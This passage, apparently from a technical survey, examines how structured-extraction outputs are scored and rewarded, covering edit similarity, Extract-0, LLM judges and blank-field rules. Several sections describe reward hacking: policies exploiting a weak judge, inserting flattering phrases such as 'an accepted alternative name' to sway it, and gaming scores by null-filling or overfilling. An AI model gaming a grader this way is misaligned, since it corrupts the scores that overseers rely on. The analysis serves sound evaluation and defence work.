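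Using several thresholds makes the jumps smaller. Besides ANLS*, Basu Bir and colleagues calculate an F1 score at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 and average the four. But the misread invoice number, the swapped date and the total of 18.00 all reach the 0.8 threshold, so they still count as fully correct.

Their results also show that a similarity score can be high even when many outputs are unusable. When an output isn't valid JSON, they calculate the similarity on the raw text. After training on inventory cards for jewelry, a small model called Donut-Base had an ANLS* of 93.6% but an averaged F1 of zero, because its outputs often failed to parse.

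### Why trainers still want partial credit

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a long, blurred description, and each contains at least one mistake. Exact match gives all eight a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them about that field. Edit similarity ranks them, and the update favours the closest attempt. *Video-R4* (2025), on questions about text in videos, calls exact match brittle because one misread character can make a well-reasoned answer count as wrong. Researchers have trained models with similarity scores for years. *Towards Escaping from Language Bias and OCR Error* (2022), for example, added an ANLS term to the training of a model that answers questions about text in photographs.

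A scorer can also give partial credit without measuring similarity. The reward in the press-release example is the share of fields that match exactly. The Harbour invoice has sixteen cells, so such a reward can take seventeen values, and an attempt with three errors scores higher than one with five. Measuring similarity within a cell helps most when every attempt gets that cell wrong, which is common for long text but should be rarer for a printed date.

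A graded reward is still highest for the correct value, but it gives only a weak incentive to fix a near miss. If one of the eight attempts has the correct value, INV-20481, and the rest have INV-20487, the correct one scores 0.11 higher on that field. Replacing a completely wrong currency code with the right one would add nine times as much.

Edit similarity causes a more serious problem when the policy is unsure. Suppose the last three digits of an invoice number are smudged, leaving three equally likely readings: INV-20481, INV-20427 and INV-20721. Each differs from the other two in two characters. If the policy picks one, it scores 1 a third of the time and 7/9 otherwise, which averages 0.85. If it instead outputs INV-20421, which takes the most common digit in each position, it always scores 8/9, or 0.89, because that number differs from each reading in only one character. Edit similarity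 therefore gives a higher expected reward for a number that is certainly wrong than for any of the candidates. Under exact match, each candidate averages one third and INV-20421 scores 0.

### The similarity function of Extract-0

Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, trained a model with seven billion parameters using a reward that avoids edit similarity. An output that isn't valid JSON, or lacks a required field, gets zero for the whole object. Otherwise the reward is the average similarity over the fields, and each type of value has its own measure. True-or-false values must match exactly, and lists first go through a matching step. Godoy describes the rules for numbers and dates in words, which in their simplest reading amount to these formulas:

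- For numbers, the similarity is 1 − |p − g| / |g|, or zero if the output is off by more than 100%.
- For dates, it is 2^(−d/365), where d is the number of days between the two dates, so it halves with every 365 days.
- For other strings, it is the cosine similarity of embeddings from MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose language model.

The next table compares this function with edit similarity for the Harbour invoice.

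| Error | Edit similarity | Extract-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Day and month swapped (2026-03-04) | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Year too early by one (2025-04-03) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Year too early by ten (2016-04-03) | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Total 18.00 instead of 78.00 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Subtotal 65.00 instead of the total | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Extract-0's function handles large errors better. A misread first digit lowers the score more than a misread last digit, and a date ten years off scores almost zero. But it gives a high score to any value close to the right one in size or time, and some common extraction errors produce such values. With VAT at 20%, a model that returns the subtotal instead of the total scores 0.83 every time. If an invoice allows 30 days for payment, copying the invoice date into the due-date field scores 0.94. In both cases, the model has taken the wrong value from the page rather than slightly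 misread the right one.

A wrong company name has no fixed score, because the cosine depends on the vectors that MiniLM produces. "Harbour Ropes Ltd" would probably score high, since it shares two of its three words with the correct seller's name and suggests a similar business. If it scored 0.8, the reward would fall only from 1 to 0.975, because the invoice schema has eight top-level fields. Godoy acknowledges a similar problem with people's names, since "John Smith" gets a high score for "John P. Smith" even though the initial could matter legally.

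Invoice numbers are strings, so they also go through the embedding model unless the scorer can parse them as dates. The scorer might parse an order number such as 3-4-2026 as a date, and a model that returned 3-5-2026 would then score at least 0.94, even though that is a different order.

### Comparisons with human judgement

Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, asked three people to rate 518 tables that software had extracted from PDF files, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the average ratings and several automatic scores, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. A score based on the longest common subsequence of the cell contents reached 0.70, and one based on edit distance reached 0.64. Language models acting as judges reached between 0.76 and 0.94. For comparison, the correlation between each person's ratings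 and the mean of the other two averaged 0.89.

Horn and Keuper explain the weak results with examples like those above. Losing a decimal point turns 1.12 into 112, and losing a minus sign turns −2.8 into 2.8. Each error changes a single character, while harmless differences in markup change many. The study is limited evidence about JSON because the software returned tables in several formats. Comparing JSON values field by field would avoid most of those markup differences, so string similarity might agree better with people's judgments on JSON.

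The study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues is closer to single-field extraction. Their alternative to ANLS, SMuDGE, uses edit similarity only for text. Numbers must match exactly, apart from changes of scale. If a value mixes text and digits, SMuDGE scores the two parts separately and combines the scores with a weighted harmonic mean, so a wrong number brings the value's match score to zero. Three researchers compared pairs of answers that ANLS and SMuDGE ranked differently. At least two of them agreed on 180 pairs, and their choice matched SMuDGE's ranking for most of these pairs in each of the three test sets.

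For example, one question asked which age group uses social media the most, and the correct answer was "18-29 year olds". Edit similarity gives "18-24 year olds" 0.93 and "18-29 group" only 0.53, but the researchers preferred the second answer. The strict number rule can also fail. When the correct answer was "2.72" and one model returned "2. 72", SMuDGE gave it zero because of the stray space, but the researchers preferred the ANLS score of 0.8.

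This is good evidence against plain edit similarity, but weaker evidence for the number rule. In the version the researchers judged, three quarters of the SMuDGE score depends on where the answer appears on the page, and the study doesn't separate the effect of location from that of comparing numbers strictly. It also covers only pairs where the two scores disagree, so it doesn't show how often ANLS ranks answers wrongly overall.

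There is less evidence on embeddings. Litvak, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Unsupervised Metrics for Evaluating Judicial Decision Extraction*, tested 16 automatic scores against 7,168 expert ratings of passages extracted from Russian court decisions. A comparison of word frequencies had the best correlation with the ratings, 0.54, and the cosine similarity of embeddings was not among the two best scores. However, these scores compared the extracted text with the whole decision rather than with an answer key. The study used the same embedding model as Extract-0, and Litvak and colleagues warn that this model may do poorly on legal or multilingual text.

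### Limiting partial credit

The simplest remedy is to require an exact match, after normalization, for every value in which a single character can change the meaning, such as an identifier, date, amount or code. According to *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025), the chart benchmark ChartQAPro requires an exact match for years to avoid accepting wrong ones. If a field has a limited set of possible values, a table of known variants works better than similarity. The press-release scorer uses such a table to map "paktya" to "paktia" while keeping Paktika as a separate province.

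Free text such as the line descriptions can still earn partial credit, but it often contains numbers. "Rope 2 m" has an edit similarity of 0.89 to "Rope 20 m", although the lengths differ by 18 metres. A scorer can give zero whenever the digits differ, as SMuDGE does for its match score. SMuDGE makes an exception for numbers that differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000, to allow for percentages and figures in thousands. This exception is unsuitable for invoices, because a total of 7,800 would match 78. Checking the digits also doesn't help when the important difference is in a word. For example, "refundable" has an edit similarity of 0.71 to "not refundable".

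A cap reduces the damage from such cases. For example, the scorer could give 1 for an exact match and half the edit similarity for anything else. Under this rule, the compromise INV-20421 for the smudged invoice number would score 0.44, while picking one of the three candidates would score 0.59 on average, so guessing a real candidate would again be the better choice. Any cap below 0.9 is enough in that example. However, capping at half also gives less than half marks to a correct description with slightly different punctuation, such as "Rope, 20 m".

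Together, these rules lower the score of the output with all sixteen cells wrong from 0.53 to 0.02. Every field except the descriptions now needs an exact match, and the digit rule gives both rope descriptions zero. Only "Tackle" for "Shackle" still gets any credit, 0.36 of a cell.

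## Language models as judges of whether two values match

For company names and free text, many scorers use a language model, called a judge, to check whether the output and the answer key mean the same thing.

Two values are semantically equivalent for a field if both are correct for that field in the given document. "Bristol" and "Bristol, UK" are equivalent in a field for the seller's city, but not in a field for the full postal address. Edit similarity compares only the strings, so it gives the pair the same score in both fields. Equivalence also differs from the general quality that judges of chatbot answers rate, such as clarity or completeness. For example, a clear, plausible company name is wrong if a different company sent the invoice.

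### Cases that the two strings don't settle

Ferguson and colleagues use the standard example of "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" in the borrower field of a credit agreement. This case is easy because the names differ only in an abbreviation.

A match is harder to judge when one value names a parent company and the other names its subsidiary. Suppose the seller on an invoice is Harbour Supplies Ltd, a subsidiary of Harbour Group plc, and a model extracts the group as the seller. Someone adding up spending by corporate group might accept that, but someone paying the invoice could not, because the two are separate legal entities. A judge with information linking the companies may be more likely to accept the wrong one.

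If the Harbour invoice said "net 30", payment would be due 30 days after the invoice date, on 3 May 2026. The output "net 30" would then agree with the key value 2026-05-03, but a judge would need the invoice date to work this out. If the schema asks for a date, "net 30" is wrong anyway. Similarly, whether an address without its postcode matches the full address depends on what the address is for, since it may be enough to identify a shop but not to post a cheque.

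In most of these cases, whether two values match depends on what the data is for. Someone who knows that purpose has to write it down, because a more capable judge would not resolve these cases on its own.

### The cascade in ReceiptBench

Wang and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure for scoring eight of ReceiptBench's 19 fields: the seller's name and city, the place of the expense, the departure and arrival cities, and three dates as printed.

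1. If the two values match exactly after normalization, the field is right and no model is involved.
2. If they differ, the scorer puts the field's name and both values into a prompt for Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters.
3. The prompt lists differences to accept: abbreviations, common alternative names, harmless typos, formatting, and trivial words, as in "The Grand Hotel" for "Grand Hotel". It also lists reasons to reject a value, such as a different entity ("Pepsi" for "Coca-Cola"), different core information, or missing or extra information that changes the meaning.
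4. Qwen3-4B returns a JSON object with true or false, followed by a brief reason.

These criteria cover "ABC Corp" well, but they leave the judge to decide whether the missing postcode matters, and "alternative names" could lead it to accept a parent company's name as a match. The judge also doesn't see the receipt, so it can't look up an invoice date. Putting the explanation after the verdict is also questionable. A language model writes from left to right, so unless it reasons before answering, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict.

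The cascade can only turn an exact-match fail into a pass, so any errors it adds are false accepts, which do the most harm in training.

Wang and colleagues use the same judge, Qwen3-4B, for the reward and the final test, so a higher score could partly mean that the policy has learned what the judge accepts. For their larger model, reinforcement learning raised F1 by 2.7 percentage points on a group of six fields, four of which the judge scores, and by 2.4 points on standardized dates and totals, which the judge never scores. These similar gains give some reassurance, because the first should be much larger if the policy were mainly exploiting the judge.

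### Instructions for each field

Ferguson and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the fields in Contextual AI's ExtractBench that need a judge, and a field passes if its score reaches 0.7. Each field can have extra plain-language instructions, such as to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent.

Separate criteria for each field handle the hard cases better than one set for every field. The criteria for a borrower field could require the company that signs the agreement, not its parent. Those for a due-date field could require a calendar date, and those for an address field could make the postcode optional.

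The threshold is harder to justify. The score a language model writes isn't a probability, and one judge might give a pair 0.6 where another gives it 0.8, so the threshold would need checking whenever the judge changes. A yes-or-no verdict is easier to compare with a person's.

### How often judges agree with people

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Scale Script-Based SCRIBES*, trained models to write programs that extract facts from web pages. They evaluated the results with a judge and cited a 95% agreement rate between its F1 score and human judgement. That figure comes from *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured something narrower.

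Their models extracted facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Harbour Supplies Ltd, city, Bristol). A program paired each extracted triple with a similar one from the answer key, and Llama 3.1-70B judged whether the two meant the same. The researchers checked 150 random pairs by hand and found 95% agreement. That figure measures agreement on individual pairs, not on F1 scores. Liu and colleagues also used a later version of the judge, Llama 3.3-70B, on the output of different systems.

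With a sample of 150, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. The mix of easy and hard pairs matters more than this sampling error. If nine pairs in ten were obvious, the judge could reach 95% by getting all of those right and only about half of the hard ones. In a cascade, exact match has already removed the easiest pairs, so the judge's accuracy on the rest could be well below the published figure.

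Sun and colleagues also checked 150 judgements of answers to questions about web pages. These answers are closer to single extracted values. Agreement was over 99%, meaning at most one disagreement. The table also includes results from a study of longer medical and science answers, described below. That study reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the agreement rates.

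| Judge | What it judged | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | Answers to questions about web pages | 150 | Over 99% agreement |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Pairs of extracted triples | 150 | 95% agreement |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Criteria for medical and science answers | 6,390 | Macro-F1 of 80 in both fields |
| GPT-4o-mini | The same criteria | 6,390 | Macro-F1 of 76 (medical) and 75 (science) |

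There is little other evidence on short extracted values. The 92% agreement with human annotators in ReceiptBench is for its similarity formula for invoice lines, not its Qwen3-4B judge. Current models would probably do better than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, but no model can reliably agree with people who haven't decided whether the postcode matters when two addresses are compared.

### Training against a weak judge

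A judge's agreement rate describes the outputs it was measured on, and may not hold after training changes those outputs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using open-ended medical and science questions rather than extraction tasks. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned.

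Four GRPO runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and judge (GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers during evaluation but did not affect the reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

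Under GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's scores rose sharply and kept rising until near the end. The panel's scores rose much less and peaked around the middle. The table also shows results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training step | Panel, medical (weak judge) | Panel, science (weak judge) | HealthBench (weak judge) | HealthBench (strong judge) |
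|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

To measure how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak judge in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to a small policy.

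The rate could rise even if the policy didn't increasingly exploit the judge, because random false accepts make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvements run out. The drop on HealthBench is better evidence that the answers got worse. The panel can also be wrong. Its members scored between 79 and 81 in macro-F1 against human experts, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B. Each setup also had only one training run.

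The policy benefited from three kinds of lenient judgement, each with a close counterpart in extraction. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a requirement, as when an extracted address lacks its postcode. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, as it might accept "net 30" in place of a date. In the other 29%, it accepted an answer that only expressed a related idea or matched the topic, as it might accept a parent company in place of its subsidiary. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

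Even a judge that applies its criteria correctly can reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and answers nearly tripled in length. An extraction judge that checks only whether the right name appears in a value would similarly reward a policy for adding more names.

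These results show that a judge with roughly 80% agreement can be adequate for ranking models and still be a poor reward. They don't give an expected error rate for extraction, because a seller's name leaves less room for vague wording than a medical answer does, and an answer key is more specific than most rubrics.

### The case for using no judge

The strict scorer in LlamaIndex's ExtractBench uses no judge, so its scores are repeatable. A judge behind a commercial service can change or disappear, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. A fixed version of an open model mostly avoids this problem, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose Llama.

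Judges also add computation. Wang and colleagues collect 16 answers per receipt in training, which could mean 128 judge calls per receipt if eight fields are judged. Liu and colleagues avoid these calls by training on string similarity and using the judge only for evaluation. Across ten baseline setups, the F1 scores based on string similarity and those based on the judge had a correlation of 0.957. But GPT-4o's extraction scripts scored higher than direct extraction by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model under string similarity (44.5 against 42.3) and lower under the judge (24.4 against 29.9).

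The main argument for a judge is that free-text fields have no single right string. "Rope 20 m" and "20 m rope" describe the same item, and no list of variants can cover every way to summarize a loan condition. Exact match is consistent, but that means it rejects the same correct answers every time. Models can also exploit simple rules. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a keyword check for visual evidence made reward hacking slightly more common on one task, while a model judge made it slightly less common on another.

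A language model judge is probably worth using, despite its errors, for free text and for names missing from a table of known variants. Identifiers, dates, amounts and names in the table don't need one.

### Keeping the judge's errors in check

Calling the judge only after an exact match fails saves money and prevents the judge from marking identical values as different. The scorer can avoid more calls by first rejecting any pair whose digits differ. It can also store each verdict and reuse it when the same pair recurs. Once a person has approved the stored pairs, the scorer can use them as a table of variants that gives the same result every time.

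The prompt can ask for the explanation before the verdict, as Mahmoud and colleagues do. Giving the judge the relevant part of the document would let it calculate a due date from "net 30", but the extra text could also mislead it.

The extracted value can mislead the judge because the scorer puts it straight into the prompt. A policy might learn to return "Harbour Ropes Ltd (an accepted alternative name)", which echoes one of ReceiptBench's criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies wrote flattering evaluations of their own answers to fool a judge. A scorer can remove comments in parentheses before calling the judge and reject values much longer than the key value. Escaping quotation marks and line breaks stops a value from imitating the rest of the prompt, but the words still reach the judge. Developers can test the judge by adding phrases like this to values known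 to be wrong and counting how many pass.

The most informative check is an audit of accepted mismatches, the pairs that failed exact match but passed the judge. All of the cascade's extra false accepts are in this group, so a person learns more from reading 100 of these pairs than 100 random ones. If all 100 are correct, the true error rate among accepted mismatches is probably below 3%. During training, the audit has to be repeated with pairs from recent checkpoints, because a clean early sample is weak evidence about what the policy has since learned to write. Tracking the share of reward that comes from the judge also helps. If that share grows while the exact-match rate stays flat, the accepted mismatches are the first pairs to read.

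## Blank fields: null-filling and overfilling

The comparison methods described so far don't help with blank fields, such as the due date and VAT number of the Harbour invoice, because one side has no value to compare. The scorer needs separate rules for blanks, and careless rules encourage a policy to null-fill or overfill. Null-filling means returning null or empty values to get credit for the fields that happen to be blank. Overfilling means giving values for blank fields, or adding keys or records that the document doesn't support.

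### What counts as blank

JSON has several ways to show that a value is missing, and some values that are easy to confuse with a missing one.

| Output | Literal meaning | Where it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Key absent | The output leaves the field out | Only where the schema makes the field optional |
| `null` | No value | The due date of the Harbour invoice |
| `""` | A text with no characters | A schema that uses it for missing text |
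| `[]` | A list with no records | An invoice without lines |
| `0` | The number zero | The balance of a bill already paid |
| `false` | No | An unticked box |
| `"N/A"` | The text "N/A" | A form on which someone wrote "N/A" |

An absent key is the hardest kind of blank to interpret. *HUGO-CS* (2026) is a dataset of experiments on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with fast-moving powder) that a language model extracted from research articles. Some outputs were valid JSON but lacked expected fields. The model may have dropped a key because the article didn't report the value, or it may have missed a value that was there. Sometimes it had used the wrong name for the field, so when an output had both a missing field and an unexpected one, the project compared the two names by string similarity.

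An explicit null is clearer, but it can still hide an error. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a check of 60 extracted records, 20 of them mostly null. Most of those 20 came from documents of the wrong type, which didn't contain the information, so the nulls were correct. In other records, the model had found details such as the eligibility criteria, but a later verification step replaced them with null, mainly when the information was spread over several passages. The two kinds of null look the same in the final output.

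Benchmarks also differ in how a model should mark a missing value. Zhang and colleagues and Barzelay and colleagues ask for null, while Wang and colleagues ask for an empty string and explicitly rule out null. LlamaIndex's scorer counts only null and an absent key as blank, so a model that returned empty strings, as in ReceiptBench, would get every blank text field wrong there. The prompt for Contextual AI's ExtractBench tells the model to extract "all the required information" and has no instruction for missing values.

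The schema can make overfilling worse. If it requires a VAT number and allows only strings, null fails validation, while `"N/A"` and an invented number both pass. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that a model writing freely can skip a field or return null when it runs into difficulty, whereas constrained decoding forces it to produce every required field.

A blank in the answer key doesn't always mean the field is blank on the page. ReceiptBench leaves a trip's end date empty if the trip began and ended on the same day, even if the ticket prints the date. A model that copies the date has read the page correctly, but the scorer counts the date as an invented value. LlamaIndex's annotators have a similar rule for checkboxes. They record an unmarked box as false if its page is in the filing and null if that page is missing, so the model has to know which pages a complete form would have.

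### How two benchmarks score the outcomes

For any field, the answer key and the output can each have a value or a blank, which makes four outcomes. The table splits the case where both have a value by whether the values match.

| Answer key | Output | Contextual AI | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Matching value | Pass | Correct |
| Value | Different value | Fail | Wrong |
| Value | Blank | Omission, if the key is absent | Wrong |
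| Blank | Value | Hallucination | Wrong |
| Blank | Blank | Not stated | Correct |

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between a value, an explicit null and an absent key. This helps diagnose errors more precisely, since an absent key may point to a formatting problem and a null to a failed search. The headline pass rate doesn't reflect the distinction, because it counts an omission and a hallucination each as one failed field. The paper also doesn't give the score for some combinations, such as when the output omits a key that is null in the reference answer.

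LlamaIndex's rules are simpler and cover every case. An absent key scores the same as null, and every single-valued field counts in both precision and recall. A model that invents a due date for the Harbour invoice and a model that omits the seller's name therefore both score 15/16 on precision and recall. The two measures differ only when an output has too few or too many records in a list, so they don't show whether a model fills in too many single fields or too few.

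The nulls in an answer key can be wrong. For real business documents, Zhang and colleagues accept null as the correct answer if all their extraction systems return it. If every system misses the same value, the key gets a null, and a better system that finds the value is marked down for inventing it. The procedure for scanned forms is more careful. If most systems return null but a minority find a value, the field is checked further. A person then reviews every field.

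### Scoring well without reading

Suppose a form has 40 single-valued fields and the applicant left 28 of them blank. Under LlamaIndex's rules, an output with null in every field gets 28 of 40 cells right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70. Absent keys count as null, so an empty object (`{}`) also scores 0.70.

A model that reads the form can score lower than one that leaves every field blank, which gets 28/40, or 0.70. If it gets all 12 filled fields right but invents values for 13 of the 28 blank ones, it scores 27/40, or 0.68. A model that misses 3 of the 12 values but leaves all 28 blank fields blank scores 37/40, or 0.93, which looks nearly perfect even though a quarter of the information is missing.

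Null-filling scores poorly on the Harbour invoice. An output with null in all seven single fields and an empty list of lines has 7 cells, 2 of them correct, while the answer key has 16 cells. F1 is 2 × 2 / (7 + 16), or about 0.17. The score is low because most of the invoice's fields have values and an empty list adds no correct cells.

That protection depends on how many optional fields the schema's author includes. Suppose someone adds 20, such as a discount code and a customs number, and this supplier uses none of them. The all-null output now has 27 cells, 22 of them correct, and the key has 36. Its F1 rises from 0.17 to 0.70, although neither the invoice nor the model has changed. Sparse schemas like this are common because one schema has to cover every variant of a document.

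Tax returns are an extreme case. LlamaIndex's ExtractBench includes 18 bundles built around the American Form 1040, with schemas of 1,343 to 1,368 fields. Many fields belong to optional schedules, and if a schedule isn't in the bundle, all its fields should be null. If 1,000 of 1,350 single fields were blank, an empty object would score 0.74.

The published results don't show how much this matters, because they don't include an all-null baseline. NuExtract3, a model made for extraction, scores 58.7% on dense documents such as forms and 25.2% on documents with a few facts in long text. Credit for blanks could explain part of the difference, but so could length, since the median is one page for the dense documents and 25 for the others.

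There is no sign that the tested systems were null-filling on purpose. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite failure as typical on dense forms, with models inventing values for blank fields. Null-filling becomes a concern when someone trains a model on such a score or uses it to choose between models on sparse documents.

VAREX avoids the problem by having almost no blanks to score, since a program filled in its forms and an automated check confirmed that each value appears in the document. An all-null answer should therefore score about zero. But a benchmark like this can't measure overfilling, so a model that never leaves a field blank isn't penalized.

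### When guessing costs nothing

In ANLS*, the edit-similarity score for whole JSON objects, Peer and colleagues ignore any key whose value is null, in both the output and the answer key. A correct null adds nothing to the score, so an all-null output for the 40-field form scores 0 instead of 0.70. An invented value lowers the score because it increases the number of fields the total is divided by. In one of their examples, the answer key has two keys, and the output gets both right but adds a third that shouldn't be there, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

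When a field has a value, though, ANLS* doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. If the right answer is "Yesterday", then "Last Week" and null both score 0. Peer and colleagues say this may seem counter-intuitive but keep it for consistency with earlier versions of ANLS. A policy trained on ANLS* therefore loses nothing by guessing when the document clearly contains a value, even if the model can't read it.

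Other scorers also fail to penalize guesses on blank fields. If only recall counts, filling every field can't lower a model's score. The same is true if the answer key omits blank fields and the scorer checks only the fields in the key. If the key for the Harbour invoice omitted `seller_vat_id`, the invented GB123456789 would not be scored.

Godoy's reward for Extract-0 has a gap of this kind. It averages only over the fields in the schema, so it does not penalize extra keys, and it gives zero for a missing required field, which pushes the policy towards completeness. The training examples probably add to this, because Godoy built them by combining fields that a model had already extracted from the text. Most fields must therefore have had a value, so the policy had little chance to learn when to leave one blank.

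### The reward in ReceiptBench

Wang and colleagues designed their reward to balance the two faults. It scores each of the 19 fields according to which of the four outcomes applies, then averages the scores.

| Answer key | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Value | Similarity, from 0 to 1 |
| Blank | Blank | 0.3 |
| Blank | Value | −0.5 |
| Value | Blank | 0 |

The credit for a correct blank is low because a high one could teach the policy to return empty strings for everything, which the paper calls mode collapse. The 0.5 penalty is meant to suppress invented values.

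How sure should a policy be before it answers? Let p be the chance that the document contains a value for the field, and s the expected similarity of the policy's answer if it does. Answering earns s with probability p and −0.5 otherwise. Leaving the field blank earns 0 with probability p and 0.3 otherwise. Answering is therefore better when

p·s − 0.5(1 − p) > 0.3(1 − p), or p·s > 0.8(1 − p).

For s = 0.9, this means p must exceed 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. A policy that reads this accurately should answer even when the field is slightly more likely to be blank than filled.

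The departure city field shows how p depends on how well a policy reads the receipt. Plane, train, bus and ferry tickets make up 28% of ReceiptBench, and most other receipts should have no departure city. A policy that can't distinguish a ticket from a restaurant bill would have p at about 0.28 and would do best to always leave the field blank. Once it recognizes a plane ticket, p is close to 1 and it should fill the field in.

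A made-up VAT number, by contrast, has an s close to zero if only an exact match counts, so a blank has the higher expected reward even when the policy assigns a 90% probability to the page having a number. Partial credit weakens this incentive to leave the field blank. "GB" followed by nine random digits has an expected edit similarity of at least 0.26 to a real British VAT number, since the two letters always match and each digit matches one time in ten. With s = 0.26, inventing a number has the higher expected reward when p exceeds 0.75.

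The same calculation works for other scorers. If c is the difference between the score for a correct blank and the score for an invented value, answering is better when p·s > c(1 − p), or equivalently, when p > c/(c + s).

| Scorer | c | Needed p, if s = 0.9 | Needed p, if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReceiptBench's reward | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| ANLS*, with 90% on the other fields | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
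| LlamaIndex's score for single fields | 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

ReceiptBench's reward is the only one in the table that explicitly penalizes invented values, but a model needs slightly less certainty to justify filling in a field under it than under LlamaIndex's plain count of correct cells. When a field should be blank, ReceiptBench gives 0.3 for a correct null and −0.5 for an invented value, a difference of 0.8. LlamaIndex gives 1 and 0, a difference of 1.

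For ANLS*, c equals the score on the rest of the document, because an invented value dilutes the score earned on the other fields. ANLS* therefore penalizes invented values least for the models that extract worst. If the other fields average only 50%, the p needed at s = 0.9 falls from 0.50 to 0.36.

With GRPO, only the difference c between the two outcomes' rewards matters on blank fields. Every attempt at a receipt is scored on the same blank fields, so adding 0.5 to the reward for both outcomes raises every valid attempt by the same amount and leaves the update unchanged. A reward of 0.8 for a correct blank and 0 for an invented value would train the policy the same way. A harsher penalty for invention therefore pushes the policy towards blanks just as much as a larger credit would, and too harsh a penalty could cause the same mode collapse.

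The table below shows the scorers' results on the form with 12 filled and 28 blank fields, assuming that wrong values have nothing in common with the right ones.

| Output | LlamaIndex | ANLS* | ReceiptBench's reward | Recall on filled fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| All null | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 12 right, 28 invented | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
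| 9 right, 3 omitted | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 9 right, 3 wrong | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Under ReceiptBench's reward, an all-null output scores about 40% as much as a perfect one, compared with 70% under LlamaIndex's rules. ReceiptBench's reward for a perfect output is only 0.51, so average rewards are hard to compare between document collections with different shares of blank fields.

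The last two rows are the same for every scorer. None of them, including ReceiptBench's reward, penalizes a wrong value on a filled field. If the invoice number is present but smudged, a policy loses nothing by guessing, although a wrong number usually does more harm than a blank. Invented values became less common in ReceiptBench after training, but the reward gives no reason to expect that misread values would too.

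### Whether a correct blank deserves credit

Zhang and colleagues define the task so that a system must return null for anything the document doesn't answer, and they credit correct nulls so that returning them doesn't lower a system's score. Wang and colleagues add that many fields are legitimately empty, such as the departure city on a restaurant bill. Someone who processes invoices needs to know that the Harbour VAT number is missing, because the supplier may have to send a corrected invoice, so a model that reliably returns null there is more useful than one that invents a number.

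But a correct null gets the same credit whether the model searched the whole page or never looked at it. A correct VAT number is strong evidence that the model read the invoice, since it could hardly have guessed the number, while a correct null in a field that is nearly always blank is almost no evidence. Credit for blanks also makes the score depend on how many optional fields the schema has, as with the 20 added to the Harbour schema above.

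ANLS* tests abstention without creating such a floor, because it penalizes invented values and gives no credit for blanks. But when every field should be blank, as for the documents of the wrong type among the systematic reviews, its formula divides zero by zero for a correct output. A system that should recognize unsuitable documents therefore needs a separate score for that task.

Crediting blank fields seems defensible in a published test as long as the all-null score appears next to the results. Readers can then see that 0.75 is only slightly better than the 0.70 an empty object gets. Failing to penalize wrong values seems a more serious fault than crediting blanks, especially in training.

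### Changing the rules

The simplest improvement is to report accuracy on filled and blank fields separately. On the 40-field form, the all-null output then gets 0% on filled fields and 100% on blank ones, and the output that fills everything gets the reverse. A single document often has too few blanks for this to work well, so it makes more sense to pool the blanks over many documents. The Harbour invoice, for example, has two blanks, so one invented value lowers its blank accuracy from 100% to 50%.

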